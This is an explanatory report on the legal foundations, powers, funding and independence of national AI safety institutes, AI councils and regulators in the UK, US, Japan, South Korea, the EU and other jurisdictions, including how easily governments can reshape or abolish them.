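# The legal basis and independence of national AI oversight bodies

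## What does it mean for an AI oversight body to have a statutory footing?

An AI oversight body is a public body that tests, advises on or regulates artificial intelligence systems for a national government or the European Union. The bodies that test AI systems are new. The United Kingdom opened its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have set up similar bodies, including France and Japan.

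Every AI oversight body has a legal basis, meaning the instrument that created it and gave it its tasks. This may be a minister's decision, an executive order or decree, an act of parliament or an EU regulation. A body has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature sets out its existence, its tasks or its powers. A statute can set out one of these without the others. It may name a body but give it no power over anyone, or it may give strong powers to a minister, who hands the work to a unit that no law mentions. The difference tends to become apparent only when a developer refuses to share a model or a new government has other plans.

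### Institutes, councils and regulators

AI safety institutes, some of which have dropped "safety" from their names, evaluate advanced AI models, often before release, and report what they find. Most have no regulatory powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill.

An AI council is a committee that advises or coordinates, often chaired by a president, prime minister or minister. It produces recommendations, national strategies, or agreements between ministries about who does what. Such a committee can have little legal structure. In the Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm’s-Length Bodies*, a guide for British departments, a minister appoints the members of a standard advisory body, and the department lends it civil servants as a secretariat. The body has no legal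 personality, so it cannot sign a contract or go to court in its own name.

A regulator can enforce the law by investigating a company, ordering it to change or withdraw a product, and fining it. In the EU, market surveillance authorities do this for AI systems under the 2024 AI Act. Data protection authorities, which supervise how organisations use personal data, do it where an AI system processes such data. A body's name doesn't reliably show its role, because an "office" or an "agency" may do any of these jobs, and some bodies do more than one.

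How much legal authority an oversight body needs depends largely on what it does. Anyone may ask a company for access to its model or advise a prime minister. But fining a company or forcing it to open its files interferes with private rights, so under the rule of law officials need a legal power to do it. Regulators are therefore nearly always established or empowered by statute, while an institute or a council can operate for years with only a minister's approval.

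### Legal bases, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

Whoever can make a legal instrument can usually unmake it by the same procedure, a principle French administrative lawyers call *parallélisme des formes*. A body's safety from abolition therefore depends mostly on how many people had to agree to create it.

The simplest way to create an oversight body is by ministerial decision. The minister sets up a unit inside the department, appoints its head and moves staff across, sometimes with no more formality than an announcement. Any later minister can merge, rename or close the unit in the same way. Britain's executive agencies are more durable and have their own chief executives and accounts, but under the government's current guidance, *Public bodies reform*, an agency still legally belongs to its department. The Cabinet Office treats new arm's-length bodies, including executive agencies,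 as a last resort, asks for a fully costed business case and requires approval from its own ministers and the Treasury's. But the government made these rules for itself and can relax them.

Public Health England, an executive agency from 2013, shows how quickly such an agency can be abolished. *How to abolish a public body* (Dalton, Amos and Gill, 2023), a study for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, quotes a leaked email of June 2020 from Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's adviser. People had repeatedly told Cummings that abolition required a bill, and he had just learned that it did not. The health secretary decided to abolish the agency that August. But some of the agency's work consisted of statutory duties that formally belonged to the health secretary, and transferring them to NHS England, a legally separate body, required writing them into a mandate letter.

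An executive order or decree comes from the head of state or government, so a minister cannot revoke it alone. In the United States, neither the Constitution nor any statute grants a general power to issue such orders, but according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), the power is accepted as inherent in the presidency. A valid order has the force of law until a president, Congress or a court undoes it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* describes a rule that three successive presidents reversed within weeks of taking office. George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked George W. Bush's in January 2009.

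Only a legislature can pass a statute or, normally, repeal one. The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies* (2006), an older guide for departments, warned that abolishing a statutory body would generally require legislation. This applies even to small bodies. The Hearing Aid Council regulated people who dispense hearing aids, on a budget of £1.3 million a year, and its own leaders campaigned to transfer its work to another regulator. Abolition still took five years, Dalton and colleagues found, because the council was too small to merit its own bill. Its staff eventually got two sections into a much larger health bill already before Parliament.

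Ministers can still abolish some statutory bodies without a new act. Under the *Public Bodies Act 2011*, British ministers can abolish by order any body listed in the act. The UK Parliament's *Public bodies orders* explains that both Houses have 30 days to consider a draft order and, if their committees clear it, can vote to approve it after 40 days. The Cabinet Office had gone further in 2006, advising that new acts should normally include a power to wind the body up later by secondary legislation under the negative procedure, in which an order stands unless Parliament votes it down. Statutory bodies can therefore differ a good deal in how easily they can be abolished, which can be determined only by reading the acts.

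An EU regulation applies directly in every member state. The European Commission proposes it, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, adopt it. Repealing it requires the same process, so no single government or national parliament can do so alone. This only partly protects a national body. The AI Act requires each member state to have authorities that enforce it, but the state chooses those authorities and organises them under its own law. A government may therefore be able to move enforcement to a weaker office, even though it cannot abolish it.

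A clause in a constitution or treaty is the hardest legal basis to undo. Amending the US Constitution usually requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and then ratification by three quarters of the states. Changes to the EU treaties must be ratified by every member state. Europe's data protection authorities have this kind of backing, since the treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights require independent authorities to supervise the handling of personal data.

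### Four things a statute can do

A statute can create a body, give it powers, protect its head and secure its budget. Many statutes only create the body, and people who call for an institute to be "put on a statutory footing" do not always say which of these they want.

For AI, the most important power is the information-gathering power, a legal power to demand documents, answers or access, with a penalty for refusal. An act that establishes an institute and lists its tasks does not give it this power, so a developer could still refuse it access. Conversely, Parliament could give a minister the power to demand access to models, and the minister could let a non-statutory institute exercise it, much as Public Health England carried out duties that the law had given to the health secretary.

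A removal protection is a rule that the head or members of a body can lose their posts only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. Most public bodies in Britain lack an effective one. Dalton and colleagues note that ministers can change the leadership of almost all of these bodies without abolishing them.

In the United States, Congress has largely lost the ability to protect regulators from dismissal without cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a 1935 precedent and ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator, without cause, even if the statute forbids it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect the members of any commission that wields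 executive power, which in the Court's view includes issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court. On the same day the Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new American AI regulator would lack.

Congress can still require the Senate to confirm appointees, or set a quorum or a supermajority for decisions. These requirements give a president less control over the agency, but they can also stop it from acting at all.

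A statute can specify a sum for an oversight body without providing the money. In the United States, one law authorises spending and another appropriates the money. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to write the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year, whereas Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but then withdrew it. Whatever amount the bill authorises, a later Congress could appropriate less.

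A body's budget and appointments can matter more than its legal existence. No minister can dissolve a British body that has a royal charter. But the Cabinet Office observed that if a minister pays such a body's grant and makes all the appointments to its board, and then stops doing both, the body "would effectively cease to exist", and its last act should be to petition for the surrender of its charter.

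### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is the protection from government and industry that the law gives a body. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, assess it by factors such as the length of the head's term, the rules on appointment and dismissal, the source of the budget, and whether anyone else can overturn the body's decisions. De facto independence is the extent to which the body makes decisions free of outside influence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti say this requires the body both to form its own preferences and to be able to act on them. Officials whom a minister picked for their loyalty may never form a view that differs from the minister's, and officials who do have firm views can't act on them if they have no money for an investigation.

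Law cannot close the gap between formal and de facto independence, because no statute can spell out in advance everything a regulator should do. Ministers and companies can try to influence the regulator on whatever the statute leaves open. Gilardi and Maggetti report that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for de facto independence. British officials have long worked on a similar assumption, that a body's legal form does not settle whether it is independent. The Cabinet Office passes on to departments the Treasury's advice that "Independence is achieved by specifying how the ALB [arm's-length body] is to operate."

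Rules on appointment and dismissal mainly protect an oversight body from politicians, but it also needs independence from the companies it oversees. Companies exert influence in other ways, such as through jobs for departing officials, frequent contact, and knowledge that only they have. Some safeguards against political influence may make a body more dependent on companies. A fee on regulated firms, for example, frees a body from the finance ministry but makes it depend on the firms if they can bargain over the fee. Even a director whom no one could dismiss would have to stay on good terms with developers if the institute relied on their goodwill for access to the models it tests.

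### One testing unit, three legal bases

Suppose a country has a Model Testing Unit with 100 staff, a director, a share of its ministry's annual budget, and voluntary agreements under which developers give it access to models before release. An election then brings in a minister who believes the unit holds industry back. The table shows what the minister could do within one working week, depending on how the unit was created.

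| The minister wants to | Ministerial decision | Decree | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the unit | Yes, by letter | Only if the head of government signs a new decree | No; this normally takes a repeal act |
| End testing before release | Yes, by instruction | Only by a new decree, if the old one lists the task | No, if the act lists the task |
| Replace the director | Yes, within employment law | Yes, unless the decree forbids it | Yes, unless the act contains a removal protection |
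| Freeze hiring and new spending | Yes | Usually | Yes, unless the act secures the budget |

A minister can abolish a unit created by ministerial decision within days, though its staff will probably move to other posts if they are civil servants. A decree protects the unit only as long as the head of government wants to keep it. A new decree abolishing the unit may take a day if the head of government leads the minister's party, but may never be issued in a coalition where the two come from different parties.

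The statute keeps the unit in existence, but how well the unit can work depends on the provisions in the lower half of the table. If the act only creates the unit and lists its tasks, then by Friday the unit may have an acting director from the minister's circle, no new recruits, and a budget that will be cut at the next opportunity. It will still test models before release, because the law requires it to, but it will test fewer of them and more slowly. If the act also protects the director and secures the budget, the minister can do little that week beyond giving a speech and asking for a draft repeal bill. If developers follow the minister's lead and stop lending their models, the unit can respond only if the act gave it an information-gathering power.

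In July 2026, days after Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister, a government fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), announced that responsibility for the AI Security Institute would move to the Cabinet Office. The institute had been part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was created only in 2023 and which Burnham was breaking up. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called the break-up a mistake and warned that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister, but a similar announcement could have closed it.

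## What legal basis do AI safety institutes have?

Ministers and heads of government created nearly all AI safety institutes by executive decision, without a legislative vote. Britain's was the first. According to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), it grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team that had worked since April 2023, and served as the model for institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. These institutes adopted its main function, but not all of them occupy the same position within government as the British one.

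The table lists ten institutes in order of founding. Funding figures are hard to compare because some governments publish a yearly sum, others publish a total for several years, and the only figures for some institutes date from their launch. A dash means unknown.

| Country and year | Founding instrument | Host | Head | Budget and staff | Provided for in an act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2023 | Government decision | Science ministry; move to the Cabinet Office announced in July 2026 | Two co-leaders, recruited as civil servants | £60m planned for 2026/27; about 200 staff | No |
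| United States, 2023 | Decision of the Commerce Department | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Chosen within the Commerce Department, without a Senate vote | Up to $10m for fiscal 2026 | No; bills proposed |
| Japan, 2024 | Government decision | Information-technology Promotion Agency | First head came from an insurance company | – | No |
| Singapore, 2024 | Government designation of an existing centre | Nanyang Technological University | Director of the university centre | S$50m for the centre, from 2022 | No |
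| Canada, 2024 | Ministerial decision | Industry ministry, with two research partners | – | C$50m over five years | No |
| South Korea, 2024 | Government decision, later backed by an act | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | First head came from a university | About 30 staff planned for 2025 | Yes |
| India, 2025 | Ministerial decision under a cabinet-approved programme | IndiaAI Mission, with partner institutions | – | ₹205m for the programme's whole safety strand | No |
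| France, 2025 | Government decision | Network of four public bodies | Two government offices steer it | – | No |
| China, 2025 | Agreement among institutions | Network of universities, laboratories and think tanks | – | – | No |
| Australia, announced 2025 | Ministerial decision | Industry ministry | – | A$29.9m | No |

### Inside a ministry

The AI Security Institute's website calls it a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A directorate is an ordinary subdivision of a ministry with no legal personality, so its contracts are legally the government's, and it has less separate standing than an executive agency. DSIT doesn't treat the institute as independent either. In its last annual report, DSIT (2026) lists two parts of the department as functionally independent (the Government Office for Science and the Regulatory Horizons Council, a committee of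 experts on regulatory reform), and the institute is not one of them.

The science secretary could therefore change the institute's name and direct its work without asking Parliament. Peter Kyle did so on 14 February 2025, announcing at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He had also "instructed the Institute to take a leading role in testing AI models" of any origin, open or closed, and had launched a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Parliament learned of the changes from a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, in which Kyle (2025) maintained that the new name only reflected the priorities the team had always had. If so, the institute's task changed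 little, but a minister could have made a large change in the same way.

The institute's remit could grow just as easily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers. They think this would go beyond its present remit and require a deliberate political decision. Giving the institute the power to make developers share their models, however, would require legislation.

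Being part of a ministry hinders the institute most in hiring. Civil service posts normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, a rule enforced by a regulator, the Civil Service Commission. The people the institute wanted were used to starting a job within about a week of applying. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute was able to hire without these competitions. A 2010 act lets the commission exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. In 2024 the commission began piloting "class approvals" with the institute. These let the institute fill certain types of role without a competition, provided it held several technical and behavioural interviews and reported back. The commission enlarged the allowance after the pilot went well.

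Such exemptions usually let an institute hire experts only for a fixed period. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the institute's head of testing as a temporary appointment approved for 24 months. An institute that hires this way has to keep replacing senior staff or getting their appointments re-approved, and it depends on another body's continued willingness to allow this.

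The ministry can be flexible about pay when it chooses. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for two leaders of equal rank. Its *Director AISI* advertisement offered £100,000 to £162,500 to the person who would run policy, national security work and operations, while its *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offered £230,000 to £240,000 to the scientific leader. The director's advertisement set an expected minimum assignment of three years, which would not form part of the contract. The minimum therefore binds neither the director nor the employer, and does not protect the director from removal.

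A ministry is a convenient host for an AI safety institute that needs secrecy. Its staff can get security clearance and work with the intelligence agencies, which is part of the director's job. British freedom of information law covers ministries, but it has exemptions for national security and commercial interests, which matter to a developer handing over an unreleased model.

The AI Security Institute's budget is a line in the ministry's budget. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) planned to reduce it from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. This is a 9% cut before inflation, while the department's research budget as a whole was due to grow in real terms. DSIT called its figures a guide and reserved the right to move money between programmes. Being part of the government also gives the institute benefits outside this budget. According to its *About* page, it has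 priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, several times its planned budget for 2026/27 to 2029/30 combined.

DSIT was broken up less than a year after this budget plan. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) reports that a digital policy consultant expected to get no work done before September or October, during the reorganisation. On 30 November, the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT.

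The institute probably gained influence from the move. Ball compares it with the Government Digital Service, which modernised public services online after 2011 and had needed the Cabinet Office's authority to get reluctant departments to cooperate. That service went to the culture ministry, which has little political influence, while the AI Security Institute went to the centre of government. The institute already had close ties there, as its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI until September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would give up both full-time jobs, become the institute's vice-chair and advise the government's new AI Taskforce on security. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, the taskforce's job includes unlocking AI's potential for growth.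 Such ties help an institute get its findings read, but also make it harder to publish findings that are unwelcome to the prime minister.

Canada and Australia also put their institutes inside ministries. Canada's industry minister launched an institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, but much of its research takes place outside the ministry. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, runs projects that the government directs, and CIFAR, a research charity, funds academics with C$27 million of the money, so the ministry does not have to hire many scientists. Australia's government announced in November 2025 that its institute would open in early 2026 inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

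### Inside an existing agency

The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a unit of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The department set up the institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and later changed its name and task. Congress has not authorised CAISI, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out. However, CAISI can use the statutory powers of NIST, whose predecessor Congress created in 1901.

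The US AI safety institute uses the existing powers of its host, NIST, and the most useful of these concern contracts and secrecy. A 1986 law, since amended, lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research agreements with companies. The laboratory must keep the company's trade secrets confidential, and it can withhold the results of the joint work for up to five years. NIST required the companies and universities that joined the institute's research consortium to sign such an agreement. For hiring, NIST has its own pay system, which Congress first authorised in 1986 and which is more flexible than the general federal scale. None of this required a new act. But NIST is not a regulator and has no power to compel developers, so the institute could not get one from it.

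The centre's weak point is its funding, which depends on how much Congress gives NIST and how NIST and the Commerce Department divide it. The $10 million for fiscal 2026 is a maximum and is not guaranteed.

Japan put its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency in February 2024. The agency is a separate legal person established by statute. It can sign contracts in its own name, and its employees are not civil servants, which makes it easier to bring in people from companies. The institute is one step further from its minister than the British one, but the economy minister still has strong control over it, because the minister appoints the agency's president and sets the agency's medium-term goals. A council of ministries and agencies coordinates the institute's work. In 2025 Japan's parliament passed an act to promote AI, which set up a strategic headquarters under the prime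 minister but did not give the institute a statutory basis.

### In a university or research institute

In May 2024, Singapore's government designated an existing organisation, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the country's AI safety institute. The centre dated from 2022 and had S$50 million in funding from the state's research foundation and digital media regulator.

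A university can hire researchers from anywhere on academic terms, sign contracts and publish without a minister's approval, which helps an institute whose main product is research. But university researchers are not normally civil servants with security clearance, so a developer that lends them a confidential model has to rely mainly on a contract for protection, and intelligence agencies may be reluctant to share what they know about threats. The funding is a grant, which a government that loses interest can let expire without having to abolish the institute. The government could also designate a different centre.

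South Korea placed its AI safety institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory with its own legal personality. The laboratory's researchers are not civil servants, but it depends on the science ministry for much of its money and has long worked on government projects.

### Networks without legal personality

France launched its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025 without creating a new legal structure. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister, steers the institute with the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise. Four existing bodies carry out its work: the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology laboratory, and a unit that analyses digital platforms for the state.

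Hiring, contracts and secrecy at INESIA depend on which member does the work. The cybersecurity agency can handle classified information, and Inria can hire scientists. Because INESIA cannot be a party to a contract, a developer that wants an agreement with it would have to sign with one or more of the members, or with the state. Each member also has its own budget and other duties, and may put those duties first when money is short.

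The technology minister announced India's institute in January 2025. Its hub is in the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth about ₹104 billion, and its "spokes" are in universities and other institutions. The mission's strand for safe and trusted AI, which covers more than the institute, received about ₹205 million, or 0.2% of the total.

China has no single state institute like Britain's. Its counterpart to the foreign institutes in international discussions is the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose members do the research. A group of universities, laboratories and think tanks, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, formed the association and presented it in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It is unclear how far the association can speak for the Chinese government.

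A network is cheap and quick to set up, and there is little to abolish. A hostile minister cannot close the member bodies by ending the network, so the expertise survives. But the network can lapse without any decision if its members stop meeting or assign their staff to other work.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Among the ten, only South Korea's legislature has provided for its institute. The institute opened on 27 November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The act took effect on 22 January 2026.

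Under Article 12, in translation, the science minister "may operate" an AI safety research institute. Its purpose is to protect people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI and to maintain trust in a society that uses it. Its tasks are analysing risks, studying safety policy, developing evaluation methods, working on safety technology and standards, and cooperating with other countries. The government may contribute to the institute's costs, and a presidential decree can set further details.

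Having its tasks listed in an act gives the institute some legal security. Officials can cite the act when they ask for money or start an evaluation, and a minister who wanted to turn the institute into, say, an export promotion office would have trouble reconciling that with the listed tasks.

The article leaves out nearly everything else that a statute can do for an oversight body. It gives the director no fixed term or protection from removal, and it guarantees no budget. The biggest gap is that the minister "may" run an institute but does not have to, so a minister who stopped would arguably break no law. This is weaker protection than the statute gave the imaginary Model Testing Unit.

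Article 12 gives the institute no information-gathering power. The act requires companies that develop the largest models to assess and reduce risks and to submit the results to the science minister, who can investigate suspected breaches and order corrections. The institute can help the minister with this work, but it cannot issue an order of its own if a developer refuses to let it test a model.

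### Statutes and coercive powers

None of the ten institutes has a statute of its own, and only South Korea's is provided for in a more general act. None can compel a developer to hand over a model or a document. The EU AI Office, which takes part in the same international network, can do so under the AI Act, but it is a regulator within the European Commission.

In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would write CAISI into US law and authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. According to FedScoop, the centre would develop voluntary guidelines and standards, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress. The draft would also require large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report critical safety incidents to the government, but they could still refuse to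 let the centre test their models.

Britain may legislate on AI risks without changing the legal status of its AI Security Institute. The Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026) announced that ministers would consider new protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, such as ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The headline measures did not include a statute for the institute.

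## Who chairs national AI councils, and what can the councils do?

AI councils are closer to political power than safety institutes are. A president or prime minister may chair one, and ministers often hold many of the seats. But few councils can give orders to anyone outside government. Most draft strategies, divide work among ministries or give advice.

The table compares ten bodies. The Saudi body is an agency with its own staff, but its board does much of what councils do in other countries.

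| Body | Chair | Members | Legal basis | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, National AI Strategy Committee | President | 50, with a private-sector majority | Decree, then an act | Coordinate ministries, check their progress, make recommendations |
| Japan, AI Strategic Headquarters | Prime minister | All other ministers | Act | Draft the national plan, ask public bodies for material |
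| Taiwan, national AI strategy committee | Premier | Ministers, local leaders, scholars, industry | Act | Coordinate, set national guidelines |
| Egypt, National Council for AI | Communications minister | Officials and outside experts | Prime minister's decree | Draw up the national strategy |
| United Arab Emirates, AI council | Minister of state for AI | Federal and local officials | Cabinet decision | Coordinate the use of AI in government |
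| Saudi Arabia, Data and AI Authority | Crown prince | Government-appointed board | Royal order | Run AI policy, enforce data protection law |
| United States, National AI Advisory Committee | An outside expert | 27 experts at first | Act | Advise the president |
| United Kingdom, AI Council (2019–2023) | An entrepreneur | Outside experts | Government decision | Advise ministers |
| EU, scientific panel | One of the experts | Up to 60 independent experts | EU regulation | Advise and send alerts to the AI Office |
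| United States, Super Intelligence Force | Director of national intelligence | Senior officials | President's announcement and a charter | Coordinate agencies, collect incident reports |

### Councils led from the top

South Korea's committee is older than the act that now governs it. In July 2024, the cabinet approved a regulation for a body of about 45 members, according to Asia Business Daily's *Steering AI Policy Direction*. President Yoon Suk Yeol chaired the first meeting that September, and the presidential office said thirty members were from the private sector.

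The AI Basic Act then gave the committee a statutory basis. According to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, the act makes the president the chair and reserves a majority of seats for the private sector, to allow industry to drive policy. This majority shifts influence in the committee from ministers to companies.

The act had passed but was not yet in force when a new president, Lee Jae-myung, reorganised the committee by decree on 4 September 2025. Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) lists the changes. The committee got a new name, 50 members instead of 45, and three vice-chairs instead of one, with a full-time post for the vice-chair from the private sector. The ministers for defence, health, the environment, labour and small business joined it. Lee also widened its remit to include coordinating AI projects between ministries and checking whether the ministries carried them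 out. The act did not hold the president to the design that the legislature had chosen a year earlier. In December the National Assembly wrote his reorganisation into the act, as Yoo's *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* (2025) reports.

Under Article 8 of the act, the committee can make recommendations to public bodies and AI companies. A public body must draw up a plan in response to a recommendation about its rules or practices, but a company can ignore a recommendation. The science minister is responsible for investigating companies. The committee influences ministries mostly through routine work. A steering committee meets every two weeks, and DigitalToday reports that its May 2026 agenda included reviewing progress on the national action plan and planning new research projects for 2027. It can therefore probably influence some spending before ministries commit funds.

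Japan's council, the AI Strategic Headquarters, consists only of ministers. Under the AI Promotion Act (English text in Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025), the prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. The headquarters drafts the national AI plan, and the prime minister submits it to the cabinet for approval. The cabinet consists of the same people, so its approval is hardly an outside check.

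Still, the act gives these ministers a power that they would not all have as a cabinet. As the headquarters, they can ask ministries, local governments and public corporations for documents, opinions and explanations. These corporations include the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which hosts Japan's AI safety institute. The headquarters can also ask anyone else, including companies, to cooperate if it considers this particularly necessary, but the act contains no penalty for refusing.

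The Japanese act also makes political control harder to undo. A university professor chaired the earlier AI Strategy Council, which the government set up in 2023 without an act. A prime minister who wanted to go back to that arrangement could not appoint a scientist to head the headquarters, because Article 22 reserves the post for the prime minister and the next two articles give the other seats to ministers. The Diet, Japan's parliament, would have to amend the act first.

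Taiwan's AI Basic Act of December 2025 also puts the head of government in charge. At least once a year, the premier must convene a strategy committee that includes scholars and industry representatives as well as ministers and local leaders. If it met only once a year, the committee could approve a national programme but could hardly supervise it.

Vietnam and Kazakhstan rely mainly on ministries. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, makes the Ministry of Science and Technology the lead agency. Kazakhstan's president created a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development in September 2025 and two months later signed an AI law that made the ministry the main authority. In both countries, the ministry that promotes AI also administers the rules for it.

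### Decrees and royal orders

Egypt's prime minister created the National Council for Artificial Intelligence by decree in 2019. The communications minister chairs it, and its members come from ministries, universities and business. The council has drawn up two national strategies, the second for 2025 to 2030. A prime minister could change the chair or abolish the council with a new decree.

In the United Arab Emirates, the federal cabinet set up an AI council in 2018 under the minister of state for AI, a post created a few months earlier. The ruler of Abu Dhabi founded a separate council for the emirate in January 2024 to set policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company. He therefore helps make policy for a market in which G42 is a main competitor.

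Saudi Arabia concentrates even more power in one person. King Salman founded the Saudi Data and AI Authority by royal order in August 2019. It leads the national AI strategy, runs government data systems and enforces the data protection law. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who has also been prime minister since 2022, heads its board. He also chairs Humain, an AI company owned by the state's investment fund and one of the largest companies the authority supervises.

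In these monarchies, a statute gives a body little more protection than a decree if the ruler can make and repeal both. Abu Dhabi calls its council's founding instrument a law, but the ruler issued it without a vote in an elected legislature.

### Expert committees

Congress provided for the National AI Advisory Committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The first 27 members joined in 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the public nominated these members, who came from academia, industry, non-profits and civil society. The commerce secretary made the final choice. The act requires that the committee exist to advise the president, but the president does not have to follow its advice.

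In an account of its impact, the committee (NAIAC, 2024) listed the appointment of chief AI officers in federal agencies, the agencies' use of a NIST risk management framework, and the creation of a White House AI Council. The White House and the agencies made these decisions, and the committee's list doesn't show whether they would have done so anyway. The White House council also had a weaker legal basis than the committee. It rested on President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

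The British government set up its AI Council in 2019 without a statute. The chair was an entrepreneur, Tabitha Goldstaub, rather than a politician, and the members came from companies, universities and public bodies. In January 2021 the council published a roadmap with 16 recommendations, including a national AI strategy. The government published such a strategy that September, so an advisory body without powers can be influential when ministers are already interested. The government disbanded the council in 2023 without needing Parliament's consent.

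The EU's scientific panel, provided for in Article 68 of the AI Act, has a stronger position than either committee because its advice can trigger a formal procedure. The European Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of AI providers, take no instructions from anyone and declare their interests publicly.

Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models. It can do so when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the "systemic risk" category, which brings extra duties for the provider. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The Commission informs the AI Board, where the member states sit, and may then use its powers to investigate, for example by demanding documents or evaluating the model. The panel can also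 ask the Commission to request information from a provider when the experts need it for their work.

The word "may" lets the Commission decide whether to act on an alert. But if it did nothing and the model later caused harm, its inaction would be harder to defend because its own experts had given it a reasoned warning. The Commission also chooses the panel's members, which gives it some control over the panel's independence. However, the AI Act requires members to be independent, just as the Japanese act requires members to be ministers, so the Commission could not lawfully fill the panel with its own officials or developers' staff.

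### The US Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead, and that it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

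An executive order preceded Trump's Super Intelligence Force, but according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), the order told the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The force appears to rest on the president's announcement and a charter it adopted at its first official meeting on 15 October. If so, its legal basis is even weaker than that of Biden's White House council, which at least had a section in a published order.

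The charter's adoption gave the task force 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force began by commissioning a study of AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The study will cover cyber threats, the protection of essential infrastructure, biological and other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". The council's members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and other technology executives appointed by Trump, according to the South China Morning Post. These executives know the technology well, but they would also bear much of the cost if the study recommended strict rules.

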